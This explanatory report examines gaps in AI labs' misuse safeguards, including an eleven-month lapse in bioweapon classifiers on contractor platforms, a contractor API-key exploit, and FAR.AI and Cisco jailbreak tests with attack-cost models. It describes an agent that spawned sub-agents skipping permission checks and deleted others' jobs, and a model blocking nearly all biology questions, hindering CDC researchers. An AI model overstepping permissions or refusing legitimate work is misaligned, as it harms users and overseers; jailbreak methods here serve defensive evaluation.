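Anthropic and OpenAI both document different storage rules for batch requests. Anthropic keeps batch data for 29 days because it has to hold the answers until the customer collects them. OpenAI keeps batch files until the customer deletes them. Neither offers zero data retention for batches, so an Anthropic customer's zero-retention arrangement does not cover requests sent through the batch service.

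OpenAI excludes the prompts and answers of customers with zero data retention from its abuse-monitoring logs on every API endpoint. It may still store these customers' batch files so that the service works, but this longer storage does not mean that batch requests get more scrutiny.

The companies' documentation on data handling does not mention any difference in blocking classifiers or refusals between batch and ordinary requests, so weaker protection for batches is possible, but there is no public evidence of it. Batch processing could help an attacker submit many requests before anyone reacts to the first. It could also help the provider, which would have time to check complete answers with slower, more accurate classifiers before releasing them, though neither company says that it does this.

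OpenAI documents one safeguard difference between endpoints. According to its help page, approved customers can have GPT-6.1 Terra's standard safeguards relaxed through the newer Responses API, but those safeguards stay in place in Chat Completions, an older interface.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let some enterprise customers use models with certain cyber or biological safeguards relaxed, after the vetting described in earlier sections, and both negotiate retention terms. These programmes are published and have stated conditions. There is no public evidence that large customers also get general exemptions from blocking classifiers under ordinary contracts. Anthropic says that the storage, encryption and review options in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards do not change how its models behave, and OpenAI says that a purchase or contract alone cannot guarantee trusted access.

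Outsiders would struggle to detect a private exemption, since only the exempt customer would notice the missing refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI could make exemptions easier to assess by publishing how many organisations have them, which safeguards each type removes and how many of those organisations also have zero data retention. The last figure would be the most useful, because those customers face fewer blocks and leave fewer records.

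## Anthropic's contractor platforms: eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers

Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. Anthropic had created the exemption by accident and did not notice it until 2026. It disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in its second Risk Report, which assesses the catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

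### Who used the platforms

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then train the models on those judgements. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation among Anthropic's sources of data, alongside web crawling and licensing. Some contractors do red-teaming, deliberately trying to get harmful answers. Contractors work on platforms that customers never see, but these platforms are still product surfaces because people reach the models through them.

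The vast majority of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Had they only rated prepared answers, they would have had little opportunity for misuse. On average, each had about 2,660 exchanges, or eight a day over the eleven months, though some presumably had far more than others.

Anthropic left the vetting of contractors to the vendors that supplied them. It wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the less skilled attackers covered by its older threshold. The Next Web reports that Anthropic conceded in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

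This was much looser than the treatment Anthropic had planned for exempt users. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that vetting would be a "compensating control" when a partner's work required adjusting the standard safeguards. The controls it later used for exempt customers were weak or missing on the contractor platforms. The vendors' vetting was often poor, the monitoring had no classifier flags to work from, and Anthropic had no reason to turn the classifiers back on because it did not know they were off.

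It is unclear which models the contractors used. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) names Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic released both in June, after the gap had closed, so contractors could only have used early versions. If they worked with models still in training, those models' refusals may also have been weaker than those of the released versions.

### Why the gap lasted

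A software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use caused the gap. On the contractor platforms, it turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. This traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so Anthropic could find it later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

A platform with no recorded flags can look like one where nobody asks anything dangerous. But even harmless traffic sets off some false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's later classifier system on ordinary traffic. At that rate, the contractors would have produced

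$$133{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0005 = 66{,}500 \text{ flags}$$

or about 200 a day. The classifiers in use in 2025 may have had a different rate, and contractors don't write like ordinary customers, but the total should not have been zero. An automatic warning about any platform with no flags would probably have exposed the problem within days.

Anthropic had promised in 2025 to inventory its deployed models across product surfaces and test whether their safeguards were consistent. Staff could have discovered the missing classifiers by sending a few prohibited test questions through each surface. But they could test only the surfaces they had thought of, and Anthropic later admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The classifiers were still missing when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. The report included evidence on how often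 universal jailbreaks were available and how quickly the company fixed them.

The omission matters because Anthropic's 2025 argument for its safeguards relied on working jailbreaks being rare. For eleven months the contractors had no biological-weapons classifiers to jailbreak, although they still faced the models' refusal training. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them. Tests of jailbreak resistance do not measure whether people can avoid the classifiers altogether.

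The Russian news article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (Darth Sahara, 2026) dates the discovery to April 2026, the month the gap ended. The press coverage does not explain how Anthropic noticed the problem or how it restored the classifiers. Anthropic also received an outside tip that month about contractors misusing the platforms. Investigating the tip may have led it to the flag, but no published account connects the two.

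### The search for misuse

Anthropic had no record of classifier flags, but it had kept the conversations, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 came out in June, so the search took place at least a month after the gap closed, unless Anthropic used the model before its release.

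The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
| Other deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they identified a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) points out that this reasoning assumes an attacker would need sustained help.

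The search is some evidence that no misuse took place, since Anthropic looked where misuse would have left traces. How strong it is depends on how much misuse the search would have caught. As an invented example, suppose there was a 5% chance beforehand that some contractor had obtained serious help, and a 70% chance that the search would have found it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

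$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.3}{0.05 \times 0.3 + 0.95} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6%. If the search had only a 20% chance of finding the misuse, the probability would still be about 4%.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which of these figures is more accurate. Sonnet 5 apparently read only what people had written, while Anthropic's newer classifiers also read the model's answers. The coverage also gives no error rate for the search.

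Red-teaming transcripts are especially hard to judge. A red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous information, so an attacker with that job could do so without looking suspicious. Anthropic had acknowledged that an attacker could probably get such a job, but its staff read only about one in thirteen of the 378 transcripts. Even if they could recognise misuse perfectly, a clean sample of 30 would leave considerable room for doubt. If a share $x$ of the transcripts contained misuse, the chance of finding none would be about $(1-x)^{30}$, and

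$$(1-x)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.095$$

Up to about 36 of the 378 could therefore have contained misuse, and a random sample would still have missed all of them one time in twenty.

The shortness of the conversations offers limited reassurance, because a contractor who used the platform for months had the repeated access that the novice attacker Anthropic describes would need. Grouping the transcripts by contractor would have helped identify such repeated use, but it is unclear from the coverage whether Anthropic did this. thezvi also doubts that long conversations are always necessary, because a single answer might be enough for someone stuck on one step.

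Anthropic's conclusion is still probably right. Very few people try to make biological weapons, and an attacker would have had to take a contracting job, discover that the classifiers were off and get past the model's refusals. These reasons support the conclusion better than the search does, since the search was weakest for the red-teaming work, where an attacker would have been hardest to spot.

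### A contractor route to Mythos Preview

The tip in April concerned a few contractors at data-labelling vendors who had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. Anthropic confirmed that they had used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic otherwise offered only to vetted partners, with no biological classifiers blocking requests.

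Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. According to The Next Web, nobody took model weights, accessed customer data or breached the company's core networks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agreed that the contractors were unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons, and thought distillation was a much more likely danger.

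The quick response limited what could happen after the tip, but the contractors had already had access for weeks. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial lasted two days at most, which suggests that two weeks with a stronger model would have been plenty of time for someone seeking a plan for a biological weapon. The contractors' purpose therefore mattered more than the speed of Anthropic's response.

The Risk Report also considered a less direct route, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to hijack an agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) while it runs without the classifiers. Anthropic rated serious help with a biological weapon by this route as extremely unlikely. According to rud.is's summary, Anthropic argued that if such hijacking worked reliably, criminals would already be using it to get free computing, and no large operation of that kind has come to light. This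 argument is reasonable for prompt injection, but it doesn't apply to stolen keys, because Storm-2139 had already sold access obtained with them.

### A higher estimate of past risk

Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", up from "very low" in its report at the time. According to rud.is, the change applies to known chemical and biological weapons, the kind Anthropic's older classifiers target. Clubic describes the new assessment as low but not negligible.

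Raising the rating was reasonable even though no clear misuse was found, because a risk estimate covers what could have happened and the February estimate had left out 50,000 people. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is the better reason for the change, since a company that overlooked these platforms for eleven months may have overlooked others.

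The labels themselves are vague. As thezvi notes, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so an outsider cannot tell how large a change Anthropic made. He does report some numbers for a separate category, new kinds of weapon made by well-resourced groups. Anthropic put the chance that each such group would attempt one at 1–10%, the chance of success at 1–10%, and the chance of use within a decade at 5–20%. It treated a total risk of 1 in 50 per decade as the high end, and cited estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Both totals match the ranges if there are ten such groups:

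$$10 \times 0.10 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = \frac{1}{50}, \qquad 10 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

thezvi thinks these estimates are too low, particularly for accidental release. Even at 1 in 50 per decade, he argues, the risk is large enough to make preventing it a priority. The contractor gap has less bearing on this category, since well-resourced groups have other ways to get help, but the numbers show how wide a range of probabilities a word like "low" can cover.

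Anthropic also judged that its models might give significant uplift to people seeking new weapons but had not reached its threshold for such weapons. In May 2026, Anthropic had changed the threshold's wording from models that could "significantly help" such people to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. It said the revision was meant to track the threat more closely. thezvi accepts the new test as a reasonable main scenario but worries that it ignores other ways a model could help. Under the old wording, Anthropic's finding that its models might give significant uplift would have made it much harder to argue that they fell short of the threshold.

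### Employees as users

Anthropic's employees also use its models through internal tools, and the company monitors only part of that traffic. According to rud.is, two automated monitors check all written reasoning from the most common agent software, but only a quarter of the software's prompts and answers that could lead to a significant action. They check 0.2% of other internal API traffic involving tools. Staff read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week.

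These monitors look mainly for misbehaviour by the model, such as deception or sabotage, so they are a poor substitute for a biological classifier. According to thezvi, they also skip steps in which the model uses no tools. The model could answer a question about a pathogen without using any.

The Risk Report describes another failure that Anthropic's monitoring did not catch. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started more agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff discovered the agents because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

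Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal work by agents running its frontier models. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls could prevent mistakes like the one with the cluster, but the announcement does not mention contractors' conversations.

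### Criticism and outside review

Critics object most to how long the gap lasted. rud.is argues that an eleven-month failure that also disabled its own logging "is not a minor incident regardless of outcome". thezvi complains that Anthropic's mistakes often persist for a long time and on a large scale, but he praises the company for publishing them and says he had expected mistakes at least as bad.

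That praise depends on the disclosure being reasonably complete, which outsiders can't check. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust did not request one for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should next time. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review part of the draft using internal messages, documents and code, but Clubic notes that this review covered the section on misalignment, not the one on biological weapons.

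Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other developers also use contractors to train their models, and it isn't publicly known whether their classifiers cover that work.

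## FAR.AI's test of four developers' models

Most of the results in earlier sections come from developers testing their own models with their own questions and definitions of success, so the results are a poor basis for comparing companies' safeguards. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, an AI security research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on flagship models from four developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports many universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

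### How the test worked

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million valid ways. The software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500. The attacks were static, meaning that the software did not adjust them when a model refused.

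Each attack contained one of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and two outside specialists reviewed each of these. The other half were less technical but plainly harmful.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped any attack that failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, then on the full 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak for a model and domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72. A small OpenAI model graded the answers, and its grades matched human graders' on 89% of a sample of 600.

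Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly every request. Given ten tries at each of the 180 technical requests, Grok 4.5 answered 15, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. No model answered any of the plainly harmful requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
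| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These counts include any attack that was universal in at least one domain. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks qualified, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Random attacks on Grok and Gemini did best in largely the same domains as the expert's attacks, so the expert does not seem to have found different weaknesses.

The researchers also tested three older models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. They found no universal jailbreaks for the first two. In biology, the expert's attacks produced ten for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

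### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the results as prices: $58 for Grok 4.5 ($24 for cyber alone), under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 for the other two models.

The $58 average is the amount spent on random attacks against Grok divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks they produced, which implies total spending of about $3,650. The $24 cyber average can be lower than the overall one because an attack that works in three domains counts only once in the overall average but once in each of the three domain averages. If testing each domain cost about a fifth of the total, $24 corresponds to roughly 30 cyber jailbreaks.

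The launch post also gives $58 as the cost of an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The paper's results contradict this. None of the attacks was universal in biology on Grok 4.5, and most jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one domain.

An average is a poor estimate of what an attacker would spend, since an attacker needs only one working jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore modelled someone who tries attacks one at a time, drops the weak ones after a quick screen, and stops at the first that proves reliable:

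$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \big[8 + \bar{s}\,(103-8)\big] \times \frac{N}{\sum_v w_v} \times R$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one request. The attacker screens each attack on 8 requests, then runs a full check on 103 requests for a share $\bar{s}$ of attacks. $N$ is the number of attacks in the pool, and $w_v$ is the probability that attack $v$ passes both steps, so $N/\sum_v w_v$ is the number of attacks tried before one succeeds. $R$ raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because an attacker is less likely to find a single idea, even in ten versions, than any one of ten separate ideas.

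Suppose, using invented figures, that a request costs two cents and one in ten attacks passes the screen. Each attack then takes 17.5 requests on average, or 35 cents. If one attack in 50 is universal, the search costs $17.50, and a redundancy factor of 3 raises that to $52.50.

The paper gives results for this attacker and for a less efficient one who skips the screen.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
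|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is over $14,200 in every domain. This figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true share of universal jailbreaks could still be as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence), and the researchers used that share to calculate the cost. In a pool of 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be 300,000 working jailbreaks. The bound is the same wherever the search found nothing, so it can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

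FAR.AI bases its claim of a more than hundredfold gap on comparing the $58 average with this limit. For the attacker who screens, the median cost across the five domains is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini, so the gaps are at least 87-fold and 36-fold, respectively. Without the screen, the gaps are at least 15-fold and 4-fold. The models ranked in the same order in every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

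### Did the failures follow the filters?

Grok's $24 cyber figure may mean that its filter did not cover cyber. The best evidence on this comes from a check in which the researchers sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak and counted how many the API rejected before the model wrote anything. In each cell, the first figure is for the technical requests and the second is for the plainly harmful ones.

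| Requests rejected by the API | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 38.9% / 38.9% | 2.8% / 0% | 2.8% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Biological | 80.6% / 83.3% | 97.2% / 100% | 80.6% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.8% / 8.3% | 0% / 0% | 19.9% / 2.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Explosives | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 5.6% / 11.1% | 100% / 100% |
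| Cyber | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 80.6% / 94.4% | 100% / 100% |

Grok's API rejected most biology requests and no cyber requests, as it would if its filter left out cyber. But it also rejected no explosives requests, and explosives were not as cheap to jailbreak. The modelled costs fit this explanation even less well. Among the four domains where Grok failed, chemical requests were blocked most often but had the lowest cost, while cyber had the highest. Cyber is therefore Grok's weakest domain by one of FAR.AI's measures and the strongest of the four by the other. A large number of similar or barely successful cyber jailbreaks could produce this reversal, but the paper does not explain it.

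Across all four models, early blocking was associated with resistance to universal jailbreaks. The API rejected at least 80% of requests in nine combinations of model and domain, and none of those had a universal jailbreak. It rejected less than 40% in the other eleven, and eight of those had one. The three that didn't were all for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model can resist these attacks without much blocking at the input. However, the test covers only four companies, and a company with good filters probably has better refusal training too.

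The rejections only partly match the developers' published coverage. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 named cyber, biology and chemistry, but the API also rejected every nuclear and explosives request. Some of the explosives requests may have counted as chemistry, and Anthropic had a separate nuclear classifier, but the paper does not identify which safeguard rejected the requests. OpenAI's monitor covers both chemical and biological weapons, but the API rejected almost no chemical requests. The monitor may still have covered these requests, because it also checks answers, and there is no harmful answer to block if the model has already refused.

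Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini, but its API rejected none of the cyber requests. The probes might act only on answers, or might have flagged requests without blocking them. Cyber was the most expensive of the four domains in which Gemini failed, which could reflect some protection there, but cyber was also the most expensive domain for Grok.

### What the test could have missed

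The automated grader missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human graders identified, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack that worked on every biology request would score 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must have varied somewhat, because the grader found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Still, these misses make the biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini weaker evidence that their safeguards hold.

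The same problem is unlikely to explain the results for Anthropic and OpenAI. FAR.AI's staff read 200 responses from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, found no successful jailbreaks.

A bigger limitation is that the attacks could not adapt. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which accompanies an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, notes that he deliberately did not make the test as hard as possible. Adaptive attacks are often the most effective against strong safeguards, but each needs its own search against the live model, which was too expensive to repeat across so many attacks and requests. FAR.AI also held some attacks back.

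Other testers had already got further than FAR.AI. AISI, for example, had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by a FAR.AI researcher, also mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

The researchers tested each model only through its developer's API and only as a chatbot. Their results do not cover consumer apps, cloud platforms, smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, or agents that carry out tasks with tools. They tested Gemini and Grok at the highest reasoning setting, which lets a model reason longer before answering and generally makes it harder to jailbreak. Protection might be weaker at lower settings.

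The costs also leave out the work of building FAR.AI's software, so an attacker without it could not expect to spend only $58. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct. Jailbreaks can make answers worse, as in Anthropic's 2025 trial with novices. Timm and colleagues cite newer research that found this loss of quality disappearing as models improve, but they did not measure it on the models they tested.

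### Cisco's conversations

Two days before FAR.AI published its leaderboard, reports of another test seemed to contradict it. Researchers at the networking company Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal investigation, gives no success rates or model versions. According to that summary, Amy Chang, who heads Cisco's AI threat research, said no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user.

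*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) also gives a success rate of 88% in its headline. That number appears to come from a different Cisco study, published in May, which covered 15 models and was not limited to biology. The highest success rate in that study was 88.30%, for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off.

The May study is more informative because it compared single prompts with multi-turn conversations, in which the attacker responded to the model. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the study used roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks.

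| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |

The Claude and GPT models did much better than Gemini in both columns, as they did in FAR.AI's test of their successors. Attackers who could adapt over a conversation succeeded five times as often as single prompts did against Claude Opus 4.5, and nine times as often against GPT-5.4. All three of Amazon's Nova models, however, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. Cisco also found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the multi-turn success rate by 44.83 percentage points, roughly half.

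Both sets of results can be right because they count success differently. FAR.AI counted a method only if it worked on three quarters of a domain's requests without adjustment. Cisco's July testers could steer each conversation by hand, and the reports count any potentially dangerous answer as a success. An attack that worked one time in nine would count as a success by that standard but would not appear in FAR.AI's table. Cisco may also have tested older models than FAR.AI did.

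Which standard matters more depends on the attacker. FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak fits a novice who needs sustained help. Cisco's results are more worrying for someone who needs only one answer and has the patience to get it.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used automated attacks that adapted to the model's replies, and counted a success only if four of five AI judges agreed. The most effective type of attack succeeded on 5.0% of requests against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8. The requests covered much more than weapons and hacking, so these rates don't directly measure how well the classifiers work. They are consistent both with there being no universal jailbreaks and with a persistent attacker occasionally succeeding.

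### The Minimal Standard and the companies' replies

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, with the leaderboard. The standard requires safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered attack of the tested kinds from reliably getting detailed help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Passing does not certify a model as secure, but FAR.AI argues that failing clearly indicates weak protection, because other developers already stop these attacks with publicly described methods. It recommends several layers of safeguards, including filters on prompts and answers and monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activity.

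*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could use such a standard when they buy AI systems or decide which models to test more closely. But developers can easily train a model against a fixed list of techniques, and a model that learned to recognise these 67 might still fail against new ones. Holding some attacks back reduces that problem, and FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

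The standard also doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, so a developer could pass FAR.AI's test by blocking all discussion of biology. Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions in July, so its perfect score in that domain shows little about how well its classifiers could tell a weapon-maker from a student. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is more useful because OpenAI had kept a wider range of biology open. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions had interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

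Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks vary in severity. His objection has some merit because nobody checked whether the answers were correct. But the researchers had chosen requests with little legitimate use, and 249 universal jailbreaks are hard to dismiss as a few minor lapses. Anthropic's spokesperson Michael Aciman credited the company's sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a reporter's request for comment. FAR.AI had sent the companies an unredacted version before publication so they could correct errors and fix the weaknesses.

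### Evidence on later models

FAR.AI promised to add new models to the leaderboard as developers release them. Other testers' results give some idea of what has changed since July, although their methods differ. F5's August index, described earlier, ranked Fable 5 highest and Grok 4.5 lowest among the models added that month. That supports FAR.AI's ranking of those two, but F5 scores models on more general attacks.

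OpenAI says, based on its own tests and others it commissioned, that GPT-6 Astra's improved resistance to jailbreaks extends to longer exchanges, where FAR.AI's method was weakest. Newer versions don't always resist jailbreaks better. In the adaptive study, the best attack succeeded on 8.8% of requests against Fable 5.1 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

In December the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weakened under sustained pressure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Prompt injection is a different kind of attack from those in FAR.AI's test, where an earlier Google model did badly, so this result does not show whether Google has closed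 the gaps FAR.AI found.

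## When a less protected route adds risk

A gap in coverage adds risk only if someone can use it to get help they could not easily get elsewhere. The length of the gap and the number of missing safeguards are not enough to determine this.

### The cases compared

| Case | What was uneven | Choice or mistake | Who could reach the gap | Known misuse or harm | How the gap was closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
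| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Hazard: only biological weapons had blocking classifiers | Choice | Any customer | None published | Classifiers covered chemical weapons by June 2026 |
| Cyber misuse of Claude, 2025 | Hazard: no routine blocking of cyber requests | Choice | Any customer | Data theft and extortion, possibly at 17 or more organisations; a handful of intrusions by a state-sponsored group | Blocking by default from Opus 4.7, April 2026 |
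| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Model: flagged requests go to a weaker model | Choice, plus one unintended gap in the cyber classifier | Any customer | No misuse published | New classifier for the unintended gap; the fallback remains |
| OpenAI's trusted access, 2026 | User: approved defenders face fewer refusals | Choice | Approved users, and anyone who fakes or steals their accounts | None published | Open by design, with stricter login checks |
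| Cheaper and older Claude models | Model: no weapons classifiers | Choice | Any customer | Limited help to a bird flu researcher | Sonnet 4 retired; classifiers on the next Haiku |
| Zero data retention | Product surface and user: no stored traffic to search | Choice | Businesses with the arrangement, and anyone using their access | Covert use of Claude by virologists | 30-day storage rule, since relaxed for some customers |
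| Anthropic's contractor platforms | Product surface: no biological classifiers | Mistake | About 50,000 contractors | No clearly concerning misuse found | Classifiers running since April 2026 |
| FAR.AI's test, July 2026 | Developer, and hazard within some models | Unknown | Any API customer | None published | Unknown; FAR.AI warned the companies before publication |

The bird flu researcher and the virologists appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company had disrupted. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that the researcher, who was outside the United States, was using Claude in work on how a highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, neither of which had biological classifiers. Anthropic believes the classifiers on its stronger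 models forced the researcher to use these weaker ones. It described the weaker models' help as mainly clerical and did not claim that the researcher meant any harm. The virologists used a reseller platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude, partly through a service with zero data retention.

Most of the gaps were deliberate, which is mildly reassuring because the developer had weighed the risk against the drawbacks of closing them. Nobody had weighed the risk for the contractor platforms, because Anthropic did not know about the gap.

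The absence of published misuse is weak evidence of safety, because companies catch less of it on routes they monitor poorly.

### A simple model of route choice

Consider a determined attacker who can choose between several routes, each a particular model reached through a particular product or account. The risk that a route adds can be written as

$$R = U \times f \times (1-s)$$

Here $U$ is the uplift the model offers over freely available tools, $f$ is the chance that its safeguards fail, and $s$ is the chance that someone stops the attacker in time after the safeguards fail. $R$ is the extra help the attacker can expect to get.

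The figures below are invented. Uplift is in points on an imaginary test of how good an attacker's plan is.

| Invented route | $U$ | $f$ | $s$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded flagship | 40 | 10% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Weakly guarded small model | 2 | 80% | 50% | 0.8 |
| The same small model with more uplift | 10 | 80% | 50% | 4.0 |

The small model's safeguards fail eight times as often as the flagship's, but the flagship provides twenty times the uplift, so the flagship is the more dangerous route. If the small model's uplift rose from 2 points to 5, the two routes would be equally dangerous, and at 10 points the small model would be more dangerous.

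A small model's uplift, $U$, can rise after release, as described earlier, even if its safeguards don't change. It can also fall, because $U$ is measured against free tools, which keep improving.

These gaps affect different parts of the formula. A missing classifier raises $f$, and zero data retention lowers $s$ because the provider has less data to search. A fallback model reduces $U$, though $f$ may be higher than on the flagship. In trusted access, the developer deliberately raises $f$ for approved users, so it has to rely on admitting few attackers and stopping them quickly.

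The formula omits the number of attackers who can reach a route. About 50,000 people could use Anthropic's contractor platforms, far fewer than could open an ordinary account, but the vendors vetted many of them poorly. The formula also uses a single number for uplift, although a novice and a trained virologist would gain different things from the same model.

### The argument that security equals that of the weakest route

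FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. The security of the whole system therefore depends heavily on the weakest frontier models people can access.

Suppose three models are equally capable of giving some dangerous help, and their safeguards fail against a certain attacker with invented probabilities of 5%, 5% and 80%. If the attacker can try all three and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

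$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.20 \approx 0.82$$

If the two careful developers cut their failure rates to 1%, the attacker's chance of success falls only to about 80%. If the third developer instead cuts its rate to 20%, the chance falls to about 28%. Most of the reduction in risk therefore has to come from the developer that has done the least.

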